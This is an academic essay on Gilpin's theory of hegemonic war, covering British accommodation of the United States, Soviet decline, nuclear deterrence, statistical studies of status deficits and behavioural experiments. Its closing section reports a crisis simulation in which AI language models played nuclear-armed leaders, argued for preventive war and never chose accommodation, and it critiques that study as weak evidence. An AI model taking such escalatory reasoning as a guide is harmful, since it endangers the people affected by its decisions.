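Gilpin explains the British concessions mainly by the need to concentrate on the German threat, but the dates support this only in part. The cabinet softened its position on Venezuela in January 1896, and Germany did not pass the first law for its battle fleet until 1898. Anglo-German relations were already bad that January, because the German emperor had just congratulated the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British-led raid, but the Royal Navy was then more concerned about France and Russia. A general shortage of ships and allies seems a better explanation for the first concession, and the German fleet a better one for those of 1901 and 1903.

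Shared values are another popular explanation. The two countries had a common language and similar legal traditions, and many people in both believed in the superiority of an "Anglo-Saxon" race. These ties probably made it less humiliating for British leaders to give way. But the language and legal traditions were just as similar in 1812, when the two countries went to war. Britain also reached agreements with Japan in 1902, France in 1904 and Russia, an autocracy, in 1907, and it accepted Japanese supremacy in the north-western Pacific. So shared values were not necessary for an accommodation, though they may have affected how far Britain was willing to go. Carr thought that if Britain had to hand over the leadership of the world, it should go to the United States, and he was not prepared to see Germany or Japan take it.

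Distance probably mattered more. American control of the Caribbean did not endanger the British Isles, whereas a German fleet in the North Sea did. Britain could give way in the Caribbean without making itself much easier to attack, but a similar concession to Germany might have left it unable to defend itself. This matches Fearon's finding that concessions become dangerous when a single transfer changes the military balance abruptly.

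Distance also made a preventive war pointless. The Royal Navy was far stronger than the American fleet in 1895, so Britain might have won at sea. But it could not have defended Canada's long land border, and no naval victory would have stopped the growth of an American economy that was already larger than Britain's. In the model of preventive war, one war settles the dispute permanently, and Britain could not expect that from a war with the United States.

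Gilpin can accommodate the case by distinguishing changes *in* a system from changes *of* a system. Britain gave up primacy in one region to protect its position elsewhere, and he considers such concessions the most feasible. He says the same of the oil-producing countries that took control of the world petroleum market from Western companies in the 1970s. He calls this the greatest forced redistribution of wealth in history, but the United States tolerated it, partly because Iran and Saudi Arabia were its allies and partly because it saw no direct threat to its security.

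The distinction is harder to maintain over a longer period. By 1945 the United States had taken over leadership of the Western world from Britain without fighting Britain for it. Leadership did change hands during hegemonic wars, as Gilpin would expect. But both world wars were against Germany, and they exhausted Britain, which fought on the American side. A hegemonic war can therefore transfer leadership to a rising state that the old leader had already accommodated. Gilpin's account of a direct contest between the dominant state and its challenger does not describe this outcome well.

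### The challenger that was declining

In his 1981 epilogue, Gilpin named the Soviet Union as the rising challenger and the only power that might replace the United States. He was impressed by its military growth, and he saw the usual symptoms of decline in American inflation, high taxes and trade problems. He still thought a hegemonic war could be avoided, partly because each superpower believed, as part of its ideology, that it would win, so neither had panicked that its position would worsen with time.

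The epilogue also contains evidence against Gilpin's forecast. He wrote that the American economy dwarfed the Soviet one and that Soviet growth and technological progress were sluggish. He thought the rise of China, Japan and western Europe might eventually burden the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Soviet Union's neighbours might demand territory and its non-Russian peoples more autonomy, and he feared "powerful defensive reactions" from its leaders. He foresaw much of what went wrong for the Soviet Union but expected it to happen later.

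The CIA estimated that Soviet output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, but only about 2 per cent in the early 1980s. It also estimated that the Soviet economy never reached much more than half the size of the American one, and many economists now think even that was too high. Military spending took around 15 per cent of Soviet output, against about 6 per cent in the United States. Expensive oil had paid for grain and machinery imports during the 1970s, but the oil price collapsed in 1986.

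In the Soviet case, the capabilities that make up power in Gilpin's sense moved in different directions. The Soviet Union was rising when measured by missiles but declining when measured by productivity, and the theory does not specify how to weigh the two against each other.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to move resources from the armed forces to the civilian economy. In 1987 he signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and in February 1989 the last Soviet forces left Afghanistan. When communist governments in eastern Europe began to fall later that year, he did not send the army to save them. In 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO, the American-led alliance.

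The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, after bloodshed in several of its republics but without a war with another great power. The closest thing to the reaction Gilpin had feared was the coup hardliners attempted in August 1991. They moved against the reformers in Moscow rather than a foreign enemy, and they gave up after three days.

### Do declining states fight?

Gilpin wrote that statesmen who had to choose between declining and fighting had most often fought. The Soviet Union is a serious exception, though one exception cannot refute a claim about what usually happens. By the late 1980s, Soviet leaders had lost the ideological confidence that Gilpin thought was helping to keep the peace. They also had a huge army, a large nuclear arsenal, and good reason to expect their position to get worse, so by his reasoning this should have been a dangerous time.

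Perhaps Soviet leaders did not recognise the choice. Gorbachev expected his reforms to make the country stronger, and saw the retreat as a way of paying for them. By the time the state was clearly failing, he had little control over it. This fits Kirshner's view that declining states misread their own decline, but Kirshner expects them to refuse concessions, and Gorbachev made many.

Preventive war does not fix the domestic problems that Gilpin blames for decline. Defeating the United States would not have made Soviet factories more productive or reconciled Lithuanians to rule from Moscow. Britain was in a similar position with the United States in 1895. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, could imagine that defeating Russia would remove the danger from Russian growth. The Soviet and British cases suggest that a declining state is tempted by preventive war only when a rival's growth is the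 main problem and a war could plausibly stop it.

Nuclear weapons are the third explanation. They made an attack on the West suicidal and also made retreat safer. Germany had invaded through eastern Europe in 1941, and Soviet leaders had treated the region as a shield ever since. With thousands of warheads, Soviet leaders could give up the shield without expecting another invasion. They did so without a binding guarantee against NATO expansion. American and West German officials had talked in 1990 about not moving NATO eastwards, but the treaty on German unification contained no general promise not to, and the alliance admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999.

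The Soviet case alone cannot show which explanation matters most, because all three conditions were present at once. The British case at least shows that a leading state could accommodate a rising one before nuclear weapons existed.

### What nuclear weapons change

In the bargaining example, the riser has 0.30 of the benefits and a 0.55 chance of winning a war against the incumbent. Suppose war became so destructive that it would do each side damage worth 1, the value of everything in dispute. The riser could then expect 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 from fighting, and the incumbent 0.45 − 1 = −0.55. Each would therefore prefer any division of the benefits to war, even one that left it with nothing.

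In this example, neither side attacks, and neither has to concede anything. The rising state is stronger than its share of territory and privileges suggests, but it cannot credibly threaten to fight for more, so the outdated division could last indefinitely. Gilpin quotes Kenneth Waltz's similar argument that nuclear weapons made force more useful than ever for upholding the status quo, but not for changing it. Gilpin also cites Henry Kissinger's observation that diplomats used to compromise because a deadlock would probably lead to war. If that pressure disappears, Carr's first condition for peaceful change is no longer met.

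A rising state has options between total war and doing nothing. Gilpin worried that it might use a series of limited wars to take strategic territory or resources. The dominant state would have to choose each time between giving up what was taken and risking nuclear war over it. Deterrence might then restrain the dominant state more than the rising one. But the dominant state could use the same tactics, as Gilpin notes, so it is unclear which side would benefit.

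The realist Hans Morgenthau compared earlier statesmen to gamblers who risked only part of what they had. He argued that the possibility of all-out nuclear war had destroyed any rational relationship between violence and the aims of foreign policy. If he was right, hegemonic war is no longer a rational way to settle which state leads.

In his 1988 article, Gilpin agrees that a nuclear war would probably escalate and that nobody could escape its consequences, but he denies that this removes the causes of hegemonic war. States still distrust each other and have interests besides survival, and one of them might still fight because it expected to grow weaker. His best argument is that leaders have seldom begun a hegemonic war knowingly, so it may not help much that nobody would choose a nuclear one, because a small conflict could still get out of control.

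This argument is right about accidents but underrates how much leaders now know in advance about how a major war would go. In 1914 many leaders expected a short war. No government expects a full nuclear exchange to go well, which gives both sides a reason to stop early. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports both points. Events that neither leader had ordered brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and both leaders backed away.

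Gilpin imagined that an overpowered Israel, a frightened South Africa or a declining superpower might one day resort to nuclear blackmail. Within a few years, South Africa had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union, the superpower in decline, had dissolved.

The long peace since 1945 is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it looks, because a gap of 81 years between hegemonic wars would not have been unusual before nuclear weapons. By the list in Gilpin's 1988 article, 144 years passed between the Thirty Years' War and the wars of the French Revolution, and 99 between the defeat of Napoleon and the First World War. Particular crises in which leaders held back because they feared escalation are better evidence.

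In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) place more trust in deterrence than Gilpin did. They accept that the United States is in relative decline and that a crisis over Taiwan could lead to a regional war involving both the United States and China. But they consider a full-scale hegemonic war unlikely, because nuclear weapons would leave no victor and because they think current military technology favours defence. They expect the contest to look more like a tug-of-war, with tariffs, export controls, rival institutions and proxy wars. They also caution that cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles may make limited nuclear use more likely, and that a foolproof offensive weapon held by one power could change the situation entirely, though they doubt that anyone could monopolise such a weapon soon.

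### Can prestige be reset without a war?

Hawtrey believed that only war could remove serious doubts about prestige. The end of the Cold War is at least a partial exception. By 1992 almost everyone regarded the United States as the only superpower, although it had never fought the Soviet Union directly. The Soviet retreat and economic collapse had been obvious. In early 1991 an American-led coalition had also defeated Iraq, whose army used mostly Soviet equipment, so a war against a third country provided some of the evidence.

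Without a hegemonic war, a state can probably lose prestige more easily than gain it. A collapse is visible to everyone, but a rising state that has not fought a major war has no equally convincing way to show how well its forces would perform. China is in this position. He and colleagues report that in 2024 it spent $314 billion on its military, against $997 billion for the United States. Its economy was about two-thirds the size of the American one at market exchange rates, but had been larger since 2017 after adjusting for prices. Informed observers can reasonably disagree about which country is stronger, and without a war they may go on disagreeing for decades. Hawtrey and Wohlforth both thought such uncertainty was dangerous.

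Smaller wars can correct a reputation that is too high. Many experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within months of its 2022 invasion, and its failure damaged its military standing. He and colleagues also describe how great powers compete for rank through state visits, embassies, sporting events and votes at the United Nations. These contests may influence opinion, but they are poor evidence of strength because weak states can also do things like host the Olympics.

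Gilpin seems to have overstated the importance of nuclear weapons in 1981, when he suggested that having them had largely come to determine a country's rank. If he were right, a state could rise without a war or a modern economy. But Pakistan and North Korea have both acquired nuclear weapons since then, and neither ranks above Japan or Germany, which have none. The weapons make other states more cautious about attacking, but that is a narrower benefit than the prestige that gets a state its way in trade or diplomacy.

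Beliefs about which states are strong can change in peacetime while formal privileges stay as they were set after the last great war. When the Soviet Union disappeared, Russia took over its permanent seat and veto on the UN Security Council, although Russia had about half the Soviet population and a much smaller economy. Britain and France still have the seats they received in 1945. In the past, the winners of a great war usually replaced the old institutions with new ones. Some scholars expect the present institutions to survive until a coalition wins a global war, because nobody has both the interest and the capacity to close them. Governments dissatisfied with them have mostly added new forums, such as the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging powers, alongside the old ones.

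## Statistical studies of status, capability and war

To test whether a gap between power and prestige leads to war, researchers need measures of both for many states over many years. Political scientists have built these measures since the 1960s, mostly with data from the Correlates of War project, which J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in 1963.

### Turning power and prestige into numbers

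Most researchers measure power with the project's Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world total on six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. The index goes back to 1816 and is easy to check. But it favours populous states with heavy industry and does not directly measure productivity or advanced technology, which Gilpin counts as part of power. It ranks the Soviet Union above the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet economy was falling further behind.

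To measure prestige, researchers usually count the diplomatic missions that a state receives. *Where you sit matters* (Choi 2021), a dissertation on diplomatic networks, traces this practice to a 1966 article by Singer and Melvin Small. The reasoning is that an embassy shows recognition, and governments cannot afford to open one everywhere, so a country that hosts many embassies is probably one that others consider important. The project recorded missions roughly every five years between 1817 and 2005.

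The table shows how the two numbers produce a status deficit. It covers the eight leading states of an invented world.

| State | Share of world capabilities | Capability rank | Missions received | Recognition rank | Status deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 15% | 2 | 41 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 12% | 3 | 22 | 7 | 4 |
| D | 10% | 4 | 38 | 3 | −1 |
| E | 8% | 5 | 31 | 5 | 0 |
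| F | 7% | 6 | 35 | 4 | −2 |
| G | 5% | 7 | 27 | 6 | −1 |
| H | 4% | 8 | 19 | 8 | 0 |

State C ranks third in capability and seventh in recognition, so its deficit is 7 − 3 = 4 places. F ranks two places higher in recognition than in capability, so it has a surplus of two. Deficits and surpluses add up to zero when both rankings contain the same states. Measuring the mismatch in the whole system therefore requires ignoring the signs, which gives a total of 8 here.

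### The first studies

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung proposed the hypothesis behind this research in a 1964 article, *A Structural Theory of Aggression*. He argued that people, groups and nations are most likely to become aggressive when they rank high on one scale and low on another. Others keep treating them according to the low rank, which reminds them of the mismatch. The high rank gives them the means to change this and the feeling that they deserve better. Galtung thought extreme aggression unlikely unless the actor had already tried other ways of raising its low rank and had some experience of violence.

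Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status inconsistency in non-democratic regimes and the import of major weapon systems*, describe the two scales as achieved status, which comes from a state's accomplishments, and ascribed status, which other states confer. Early researchers called a mismatch between them status inconsistency. The mismatch resembles Gilpin's gap between power and prestige, though Galtung's account depends on resentment and Gilpin's on calculation.

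In 1971 Michael Wallace reported that total status inconsistency in the international system was related to the amount of war that followed, most strongly roughly ten to fifteen years later. His 1973 book, *War and Rank among Nations*, covered the most influential and diplomatically active states from 1825 to 1964. He ranked their capability separately by population, iron and steel output, size of armed forces and military spending, and compared each ranking with the ranking by diplomatic missions received. He measured war by casualties and duration.

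A long delay would fit Gilpin's view that pressure builds up for years before a crisis. But the correlation between inconsistency and war varied with the measure of capability, the period and the delay, as Houweling and Pires-Nijsse (1976) noted in a Dutch review of the book. A researcher who tries four measures, four delays and two periods gets 32 correlations, and one or two of them would probably look significant by chance even if inconsistency and war were unrelated. There were also only 28 observations, one for every five years from 1825 to 1964, and the two world wars account for most of the casualties. Wallace's result therefore depends heavily on the level of inconsistency in the years before those two wars.

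James Lee Ray looked at individual states instead. If inconsistency leads to war, states whose rank fell short of their capabilities should have fought more than others. In 1974 he reported finding no such pattern among European states between 1816 and 1970.

Wallace and Ray could both be right. Houweling and Pires-Nijsse list several ways in which inconsistency and war could rise together across a system. The states with the mismatch might do the fighting, or other states might fight more when there are many mismatches around them. A system-wide correlation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and Ray's result counts only against the first. Gilpin's theory allows for a frightened dominant state, whose rank still matches its power, to start a war because of another state's deficit.

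In *Status inconsistency and international war* (1995), Volgy and Mayhall argued that status inconsistency is associated with frequent wars only under certain conditions in the international system. They thought the system had changed substantially between 1950 and 1987, so they split those years into two periods, and they found the association in only one. Neither period included a hegemonic war.

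### Renshon's status deficits

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon revived the question with better data and methods. In his 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Fighting for Status*, he found that states with less status than their capabilities warranted were much more likely than satisfied states to start militarised disputes, at almost every level of intensity. He developed the analysis in a 2016 article and a 2017 book chapter, both titled *Status Deficits and War*.

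In the 2016 article, Renshon replaced the simple count of missions with a measure based on the whole diplomatic network. In such a measure, a mission from a widely recognised state counts for more than one from a state that few others recognise. Google's original method of ranking web pages similarly gave more weight to links from pages that many others linked to. State C in the table might improve its position by gaining an embassy from A, even if it lost one from a small neighbour.

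Renshon also calculated deficits within clusters of states with close diplomatic ties, which he identified with an algorithm, because governments probably do not compare themselves with every country in the world. The choice of comparison group can greatly change the result. In the invented example, C has a deficit of 4 when compared with all other states. In a group of C, E, G and H, it ranks first in capability and third in recognition, a deficit of 2. In a group of A, B, C and H, it ranks third on both scales and has no deficit.

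He found that states with status deficits were significantly more likely to start both wars and lesser disputes, and that deficits within a state's own cluster were especially important. This is the best statistical support for the claim that states fight when others rank them below their strength. It also fits Hawtrey's reasoning better than Wallace's result does, because it identifies the underrated state as the one that starts the dispute.

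How much this matters in practice depends on how often states start wars. Suppose a typical state has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war in a given year, and a large deficit doubles this to 1 per cent. A doubling would be a large effect by the standards of this research, but it would raise the state's chance of starting at least one war over ten years only from about 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

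### What a deficit adds to capability

Because a deficit is the difference between two ranks, a researcher cannot change it while holding both ranks constant. Houweling and Pires-Nijsse raised this problem about Wallace's work, and it affects later studies too. Let K be a state's capability rank and R its recognition rank, so that its deficit is R − K. Suppose a researcher predicts the chance of a dispute from the deficit, with weight b, and from capability rank, with weight c. The prediction can then be rearranged:

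b(R − K) + cK = bR + (c − b)K.

Because the two sides give exactly the same predictions, the finding that states with larger deficits start more disputes is the same as the finding that, among equally capable states, those with less recognition start more. The second version does not involve a gap and is open to other explanations. Some states may have few embassies because they are aggressive, poorly governed or hostile to their neighbours, and they may start disputes for the same reasons.

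In practice, researchers usually control for the capability index rather than the rank, so the two versions are no longer identical. But if they assume the wrong shape for the effect of capability, the estimated effect of the deficit can include part of it.

### Does fighting raise a state's rank?

In the 2016 article, Renshon reported that both starting a dispute and winning one brought states substantial gains in status over the next five and ten years.

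Ward (2020) argues in *Status from fighting?* that such findings come from an error in the statistical model. Researchers had controlled for capability as though each additional point on the index had the same effect on later changes in diplomatic rank, but Ward found that the relationship was nonlinear. Once he allowed for this, starting a dispute no longer appeared to raise a state's diplomatic rank, and the estimated benefit of winning one was smaller.

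Assuming the wrong shape for the relationship between a state's size and its rise in rank could produce a false result. Suppose middle-sized states tend to rise faster than either the weakest or the strongest states, and also start more disputes than the weakest. A straight line would underestimate how much middle-sized states should rise because of their size alone. Some of the unexplained rise would then look like an effect of the disputes they had started, even if fighting did nothing for them.

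Ward's result does not refute the link between deficits and disputes, because governments may fight for status in the mistaken belief that fighting will raise it. Gilpin's theory also requires only that states benefit from winning, not from starting a fight. Ward's analysis still finds a benefit from victory, which is consistent with the theory, though the benefit is smaller than earlier estimates suggested. Ward warns that the problem may affect other studies that use the index as a control, which include much of the statistical research on war.

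### Low rank or falling rank?

Choi's dissertation complicates the idea that poorly recognised states start disputes. Choi studies brokers, which are states that connect other states with no direct diplomatic ties to each other. Between 1817 and 2001, brokers were more likely than other states to start militarised disputes, and the marginal effect of being a broker was nearly twice that of military capability. Choi argues that diplomatic ties help a state gather information about its opponents and design policies to use against them.

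A broker is not necessarily the state with the most missions, so this does not directly contradict Renshon. But it shows that diplomatic connections can be useful in a dispute as well as a sign of respect. A researcher who treats them only as a measure of status may confuse the two.

In a later article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Choi objects that most researchers have studied mismatches between capability and recognition without reaching a consensus. Choi instead measures whether a state's standing is declining. A state can belong to several diplomatic communities at once, such as a regional group and a group of major powers, and Choi counts its standing as declining when its ties across them weaken. Using nearly 200 years of data, Choi finds that such a decline significantly increases the likelihood that a state will start a dispute.

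If the finding holds up, it matters for Gilpin's theory, because losing recognition can either widen or narrow the gap between a state's power and its prestige. An underrated state that loses embassies becomes more underrated, while an overrated one moves closer to its proper rank. Gilpin's remark that the governance of a system breaks down as perceptions catch up with power suggests that a loss of recognition could also be dangerous when the state is overrated. To test this, a researcher would have to estimate the effect of falling recognition separately for underrated and overrated states.

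States can also respond to a deficit in other ways. Johnson and Shreve see conflict as a last resort and study whether dissatisfied non-democratic governments import major weapons instead. This resembles Galtung's condition that a state must first have tried other remedies. A study of disputes alone could therefore miss many of the effects of a deficit. The weapons might later make war more likely, or they might satisfy a government that wanted others to take it seriously.

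### What embassies measure

Gilpin uses "prestige" to mean a reputation for power, which an embassy count does not measure. A country can host many embassies because it is rich, neutral or a convenient meeting place, without anyone thinking it would do well in a war. In a 2014 review of research on motives for war, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth define reputation as a belief about an actor's traits or likely behaviour and treat status as a separate concept. By their definitions, Gilpin's prestige is a kind of reputation.

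*Dependent Diplomacy* (2013) describes how states also open or withhold diplomatic ties to signal what they think of a regime or its policies, largely taking their cues from their diplomatic partners. Choi's dissertation similarly finds that governments look to other countries when deciding whether to end a diplomatic relationship. Because one government's decision can lead to several others, the loss of five embassies does not necessarily reflect five independent judgements of a state's importance.

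China shows how misleading the measure can be. In the 1960s the People's Republic had a huge army and population but relatively few embassies, which gave it a large status deficit. It had so few mainly because many governments still recognised the Nationalist government in Taiwan, instead of the Communist one in Beijing, as the government of China. They could do so without underestimating the Communist army, which had fought the Americans to a standstill in Korea. A researcher would nevertheless count China's 1962 war with India in favour of the theory.

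It also matters who sends the embassies. In a discussion of Renshon's book on H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, Joslyn Barnhart asks whom a dissatisfied state is trying to impress. From Renshon's evidence on Germany before the First World War, Barnhart concludes that its efforts to raise its status were aimed almost entirely at Britain and France. A network measure gives British and French missions extra weight, but most capitals had both, so their presence in Berlin is weak evidence of what the two governments thought of German strength.

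*The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review essay on several books, describes a dispute among scholars over whether "status" should refer mainly to a state's standing or to its membership of a group. A government that wants others to accept it as a great power may care little about moving from ninth to eighth in a ranking. The reviewed scholars also disagree about whether quantitative or qualitative methods capture status best.

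Yu (2025), in the master's thesis *Remeasuring Status*, tries to avoid relying on one measure by combining material capabilities, membership of international institutions, diplomatic recognition and prestige for 1960 to 2015. Yu finds that these dimensions are related but distinct, and that status inconsistency generally fell over the period. Gilpin might see this decline as a reason why no hegemonic war occurred, but nuclear deterrence would also explain the peace. Because the dimensions are distinct, a different combination could produce a different trend. A better test of Gilpin's theory would use contemporaries' estimates of who would win a war, from sources such as military attachés' reports or staff assessments, although these would be much harder to collect for two centuries.

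### From disputes to hegemonic wars

The diplomatic data begin in 1817, two years after Napoleon's final defeat. They therefore cover only two hegemonic wars, the world wars, which Gilpin later counted as one. Statisticians cannot estimate the causes of an event that appears only once or twice in their data. Adding thousands of annual observations of other states doesn't help, because they include no more hegemonic wars.

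Researchers can study many more cases by looking at militarised disputes, which the Correlates of War project defines as cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The project has recorded more than 2,000 of these disputes since 1816, but only 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Many of the disputes were minor, such as the seizure of a fishing boat. Applying the results to hegemonic war requires assuming that small confrontations and the largest wars have the same causes. Gilpin's distinction between ordinary and hegemonic wars rules out that assumption.

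Another method is to examine the motives behind each war. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow concludes from a collection of cases that states have fought mainly for standing, with security and wealth as secondary motives. He finds that the most aggressive states were rising powers that wanted recognition as great powers and dominant powers that wanted hegemony. He also finds that states rarely chose to start systemic wars, and usually misjudged another state's strength or willingness to fight. This second finding concerns the kind of war Gilpin studies, and it supports his view that leaders seldom knowingly begin a hegemonic war. But a historian has to judge the motives, often from documents that other historians read differently, and the collection includes only wars, as Gilpin's and Levy's lists do.

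The studies of status deficits test one part of Gilpin's theory, the claim that a state is more likely to challenge others when its recognised rank is below its power. Renshon's results support that claim for ordinary disputes. They give less support to the idea that a declining state whose rank exceeds its power will attack first. Such a state has a status surplus, and a simple model in which deficits increase the risk of conflict predicts that surpluses will reduce it. The results do not rule out preventive war, which depends on expectations that measures of rank and capability do not capture.

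Embassy counts do not measure the other half of disequilibrium, the mismatch between power and the inherited territory and rules. Herrera and colleagues come closer by comparing military power with political power. A direct test would have to compare what each state was entitled to under existing treaties, borders and institutions with what it could probably have won by force. Two states with equal capabilities and the same number of embassies could differ greatly in this respect, as France and West Germany did in the 1980s, when only France had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

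## Experiments with people and simulations with AI models

Experiments can test, on a small scale, some of the motives that hegemonic war theory attributes to leaders. A researcher can put people in the same situation, vary only the expected decline or the threat to their standing, and see whether they behave differently. Historians cannot make this comparison for 1914, because they cannot rerun it with German leaders who expected to stay ahead of Russia. Experiments cannot reproduce a hegemonic war, however.

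### Bargaining with a player who will soon be stronger

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley paid 72 students to play a version of Fearon's model of preventive war. In each period, a pair of students divided a prize of one point, worth a dollar. The rising player offered a split, and the declining player accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost each player 0.2 points and led to a lottery whose winner took the whole prize in every remaining period. The rising player had a 30 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70 per cent chance from the second period on. Both players knew these odds, so neither was uncertain about the other's strength.

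After each period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue, with Tingley setting the chance at 70 per cent for half the students and 30 per cent for the rest. At 70 per cent, the declining player can expect about 2.1 points from rejecting the first offer. Accepting is worth at most 1.6 points, even if the rising player offers the whole first prize, because the rising player can then keep most of the later ones. No first offer is good enough, so the model predicts a fight. At 30 per cent, there will probably be no later prizes, and a declining player who cares only about money should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

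Each student played eleven opponents, then played the same eleven again. The table shows how often declining players rejected the first offer.

| First offers | Round | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | First | 55% | 54% |
| All offers | Second | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | First | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | Second | 35% | 61% |

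In the second round, students with more of a future at stake rejected more offers, as the model predicts. The 12-point difference across all offers is fairly weak evidence (p = 0.08). The 26-point difference among generous offers is much stronger evidence (p < 0.01) and the better test, because the model implies that players with a short future should accept most of these offers.

The students were still far from the model's predictions. With a long future, they accepted 39 per cent of the generous offers in the second round, although they should have refused them all. With a short future, they rejected about half of all offers, partly because the rising players offered too little, an average of 0.63 in the second round.

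The effect of practice matters for Gilpin's theory because governments get no practice at hegemonic war. In the first round, the two groups rejected offers about equally often overall. Tingley also ran the game with a game theory class, testing some students before a lecture on repeated games and others after. Those who had heard the lecture were nine percentage points more likely to reject the first offer, though the margin of error included zero. Tingley thinks experienced decision makers would behave more like the model. If so, expert advice could make preventive war more tempting.

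The shift in power was equally large in both groups, so the experiment shows only that people fight more when the future matters more. Without a group that faced no shift, it is hard to tell how many students rejected an offer because they feared decline and how many because they found it insulting. The 0.2 points lost by fighting were also a smaller share of the possible winnings in the longer game, which had more prizes.

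### Decline and public support for force

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley varied the size of the power shift. In the winter of 2013–14, he asked 1,372 Americans about an imaginary island that the United States shared with another country, which now wanted a small part of the American territory. Some respondents read that the other country would become slightly more powerful, and others that it would become much more powerful. Some also read that both countries would publicly agree to the new division.

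Respondents were most willing to reject the proposal when they expected a large shift and had read nothing about an agreement. Tingley asked them to explain their answers in their own words, and the most common argument was that the United States should use its advantage while it still had one. Others wrote about the cost of war, or suggested diplomacy or selling the island. Many people therefore reasoned as the bargaining models assume, but many others did not.

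A public agreement removed the effect of the large shift, although in the bargaining models it should make no difference. Tingley suspects that people value consistency, though he could not rule out other explanations. A rising state might therefore be able to calm a foreign public without giving up much. But trust in such agreements can be misplaced, as it was when Chamberlain brought a signed statement home from Munich.

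In a second survey, Tingley gave 1,388 other Americans a scenario in which the United States had grown stronger since the two countries divided the island. Respondents in the first survey had been more willing to refuse the other country's demand than these respondents were to demand more land. Tingley also told them that many Americans disliked the existing division, and in a separate test without that sentence, support for changing the division disappeared.

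Tingley asked one group about giving up land and the other about taking it, so the results may not show that decline makes people more aggressive than growth does. People may be readier to defend territory than to seize it, whichever way power is moving. His respondents were also citizens of the leading state, who had less to resent than people in most other states. Germans in 1910 or Japanese in 1935 might have answered the second survey differently.

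### Threatened status among officials

Renshon's statistical work on status deficits could not show that a concern for rank had caused any dispute, so in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) he tried to create that concern in a laboratory. He recruited 77 people from an executive programme at Harvard, mostly senior American civil servants and military officers around the rank of colonel, and compared them with 64 Boston-area adults of similar age, sex and education.

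Renshon randomly assigned people to write about a situation at work in which they might lose status, one in which they might gain it, or a typical day. They then played a game in which they held half an island and 100 soldiers, worth $10 in real money. They could stop at any time and keep what they had left, or spend up to 15 soldiers a turn on a tiny chance of capturing the whole island and winning $200. Renshon set the odds so that players lost ground every turn, and nobody won. The amount they spent therefore measured how long they would keep spending on a losing effort.

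Those who wrote about losing status felt lower in status afterwards and, on average, spent more on the game. But the difference in spending was not statistically significant, so the article's abstract overstates the result by reporting strong evidence that a fear of losing status impairs decisions.

The effect depended on how powerful people were. Renshon measured power by membership of the Harvard group, by how many people they had managed, and by their own sense of authority. Among people who had written about losing status, those with little power spent more than average and those with a lot spent less. Power made no detectable difference among people who had written about a typical day. The pattern was clearer for the two detailed measures than for membership of the Harvard group.

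Renshon suggests that leaders of a rising country may feel powerful enough to ignore slights, and that this might explain China's restraint about claiming higher status. Leaders who think their country is weakening would be more vulnerable to slights, which would fit Gilpin's account of dominant states that hold on to commitments they can no longer afford. But Renshon measured participants' authority at work, and even the president of a declining country has a lot of authority at work. He also threatened participants' personal standing among colleagues, which may not feel the same as a threat to their country's rank.

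The game measured refusal to quit, so it provides little evidence about why anyone starts a war. The groups were also small, with about 26 members of the Harvard programme writing each type of essay.

### A nuclear crisis between AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in a crisis simulation. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

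The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. Both models moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on enemy cities. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and disclosed this only to the side responsible.

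Two of the seven scenarios cast one state as a rising power and the other as a declining hegemon. Payne reports that every game with these scenarios contained preventive reasoning. He considers this strong support for power transition theory.

Across all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for accommodation or withdrawal, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

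### Why this is weak evidence for the theory

Much of the reasoning that Payne found in the models was already in their instructions. When explaining its moves, Claude Sonnet 4 twice attributed the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" to its instructions. The scenario text that Payne prints does not contain those words, but it does call the crisis the rising state's "moment to challenge the established order" and warn the hegemon that appearing weak will accelerate its decline. A model that repeats this reasoning is following its instructions, so its answers are not independent evidence of why declining states fight.

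Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting influenced the models. He replies that models given the same state profiles behaved very differently from one another, so the setting cannot have determined what they did. This is a good answer for the behaviour that varied, but not for preventive reasoning, which appeared in every power transition game, as one would expect if the instructions had prompted it.

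The models were also trained on a large body of writing on strategy. If that writing included Thucydides, Organski and Gilpin, or the many authors who repeat their arguments, a model that produces those arguments shows how familiar the theory is and adds no new evidence for it.

Payne does not say how many power transition games there were, but there were at most six, because only nine of the 21 games had no deadline and at least three of those used a scenario about alliances. Even if the games were independent, finding a preventive argument in six out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 54 per cent. The models also wrote about 37,000 words per game on average, so finding such an argument in each game was not a very demanding test. The count would be more informative if compared with the same count for games in which neither state was declining.

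Models that wrote arguments for preventive war did not always make aggressive moves. GPT-5.2 wrote such arguments but played cautiously in the power transition games and lost to the other models.

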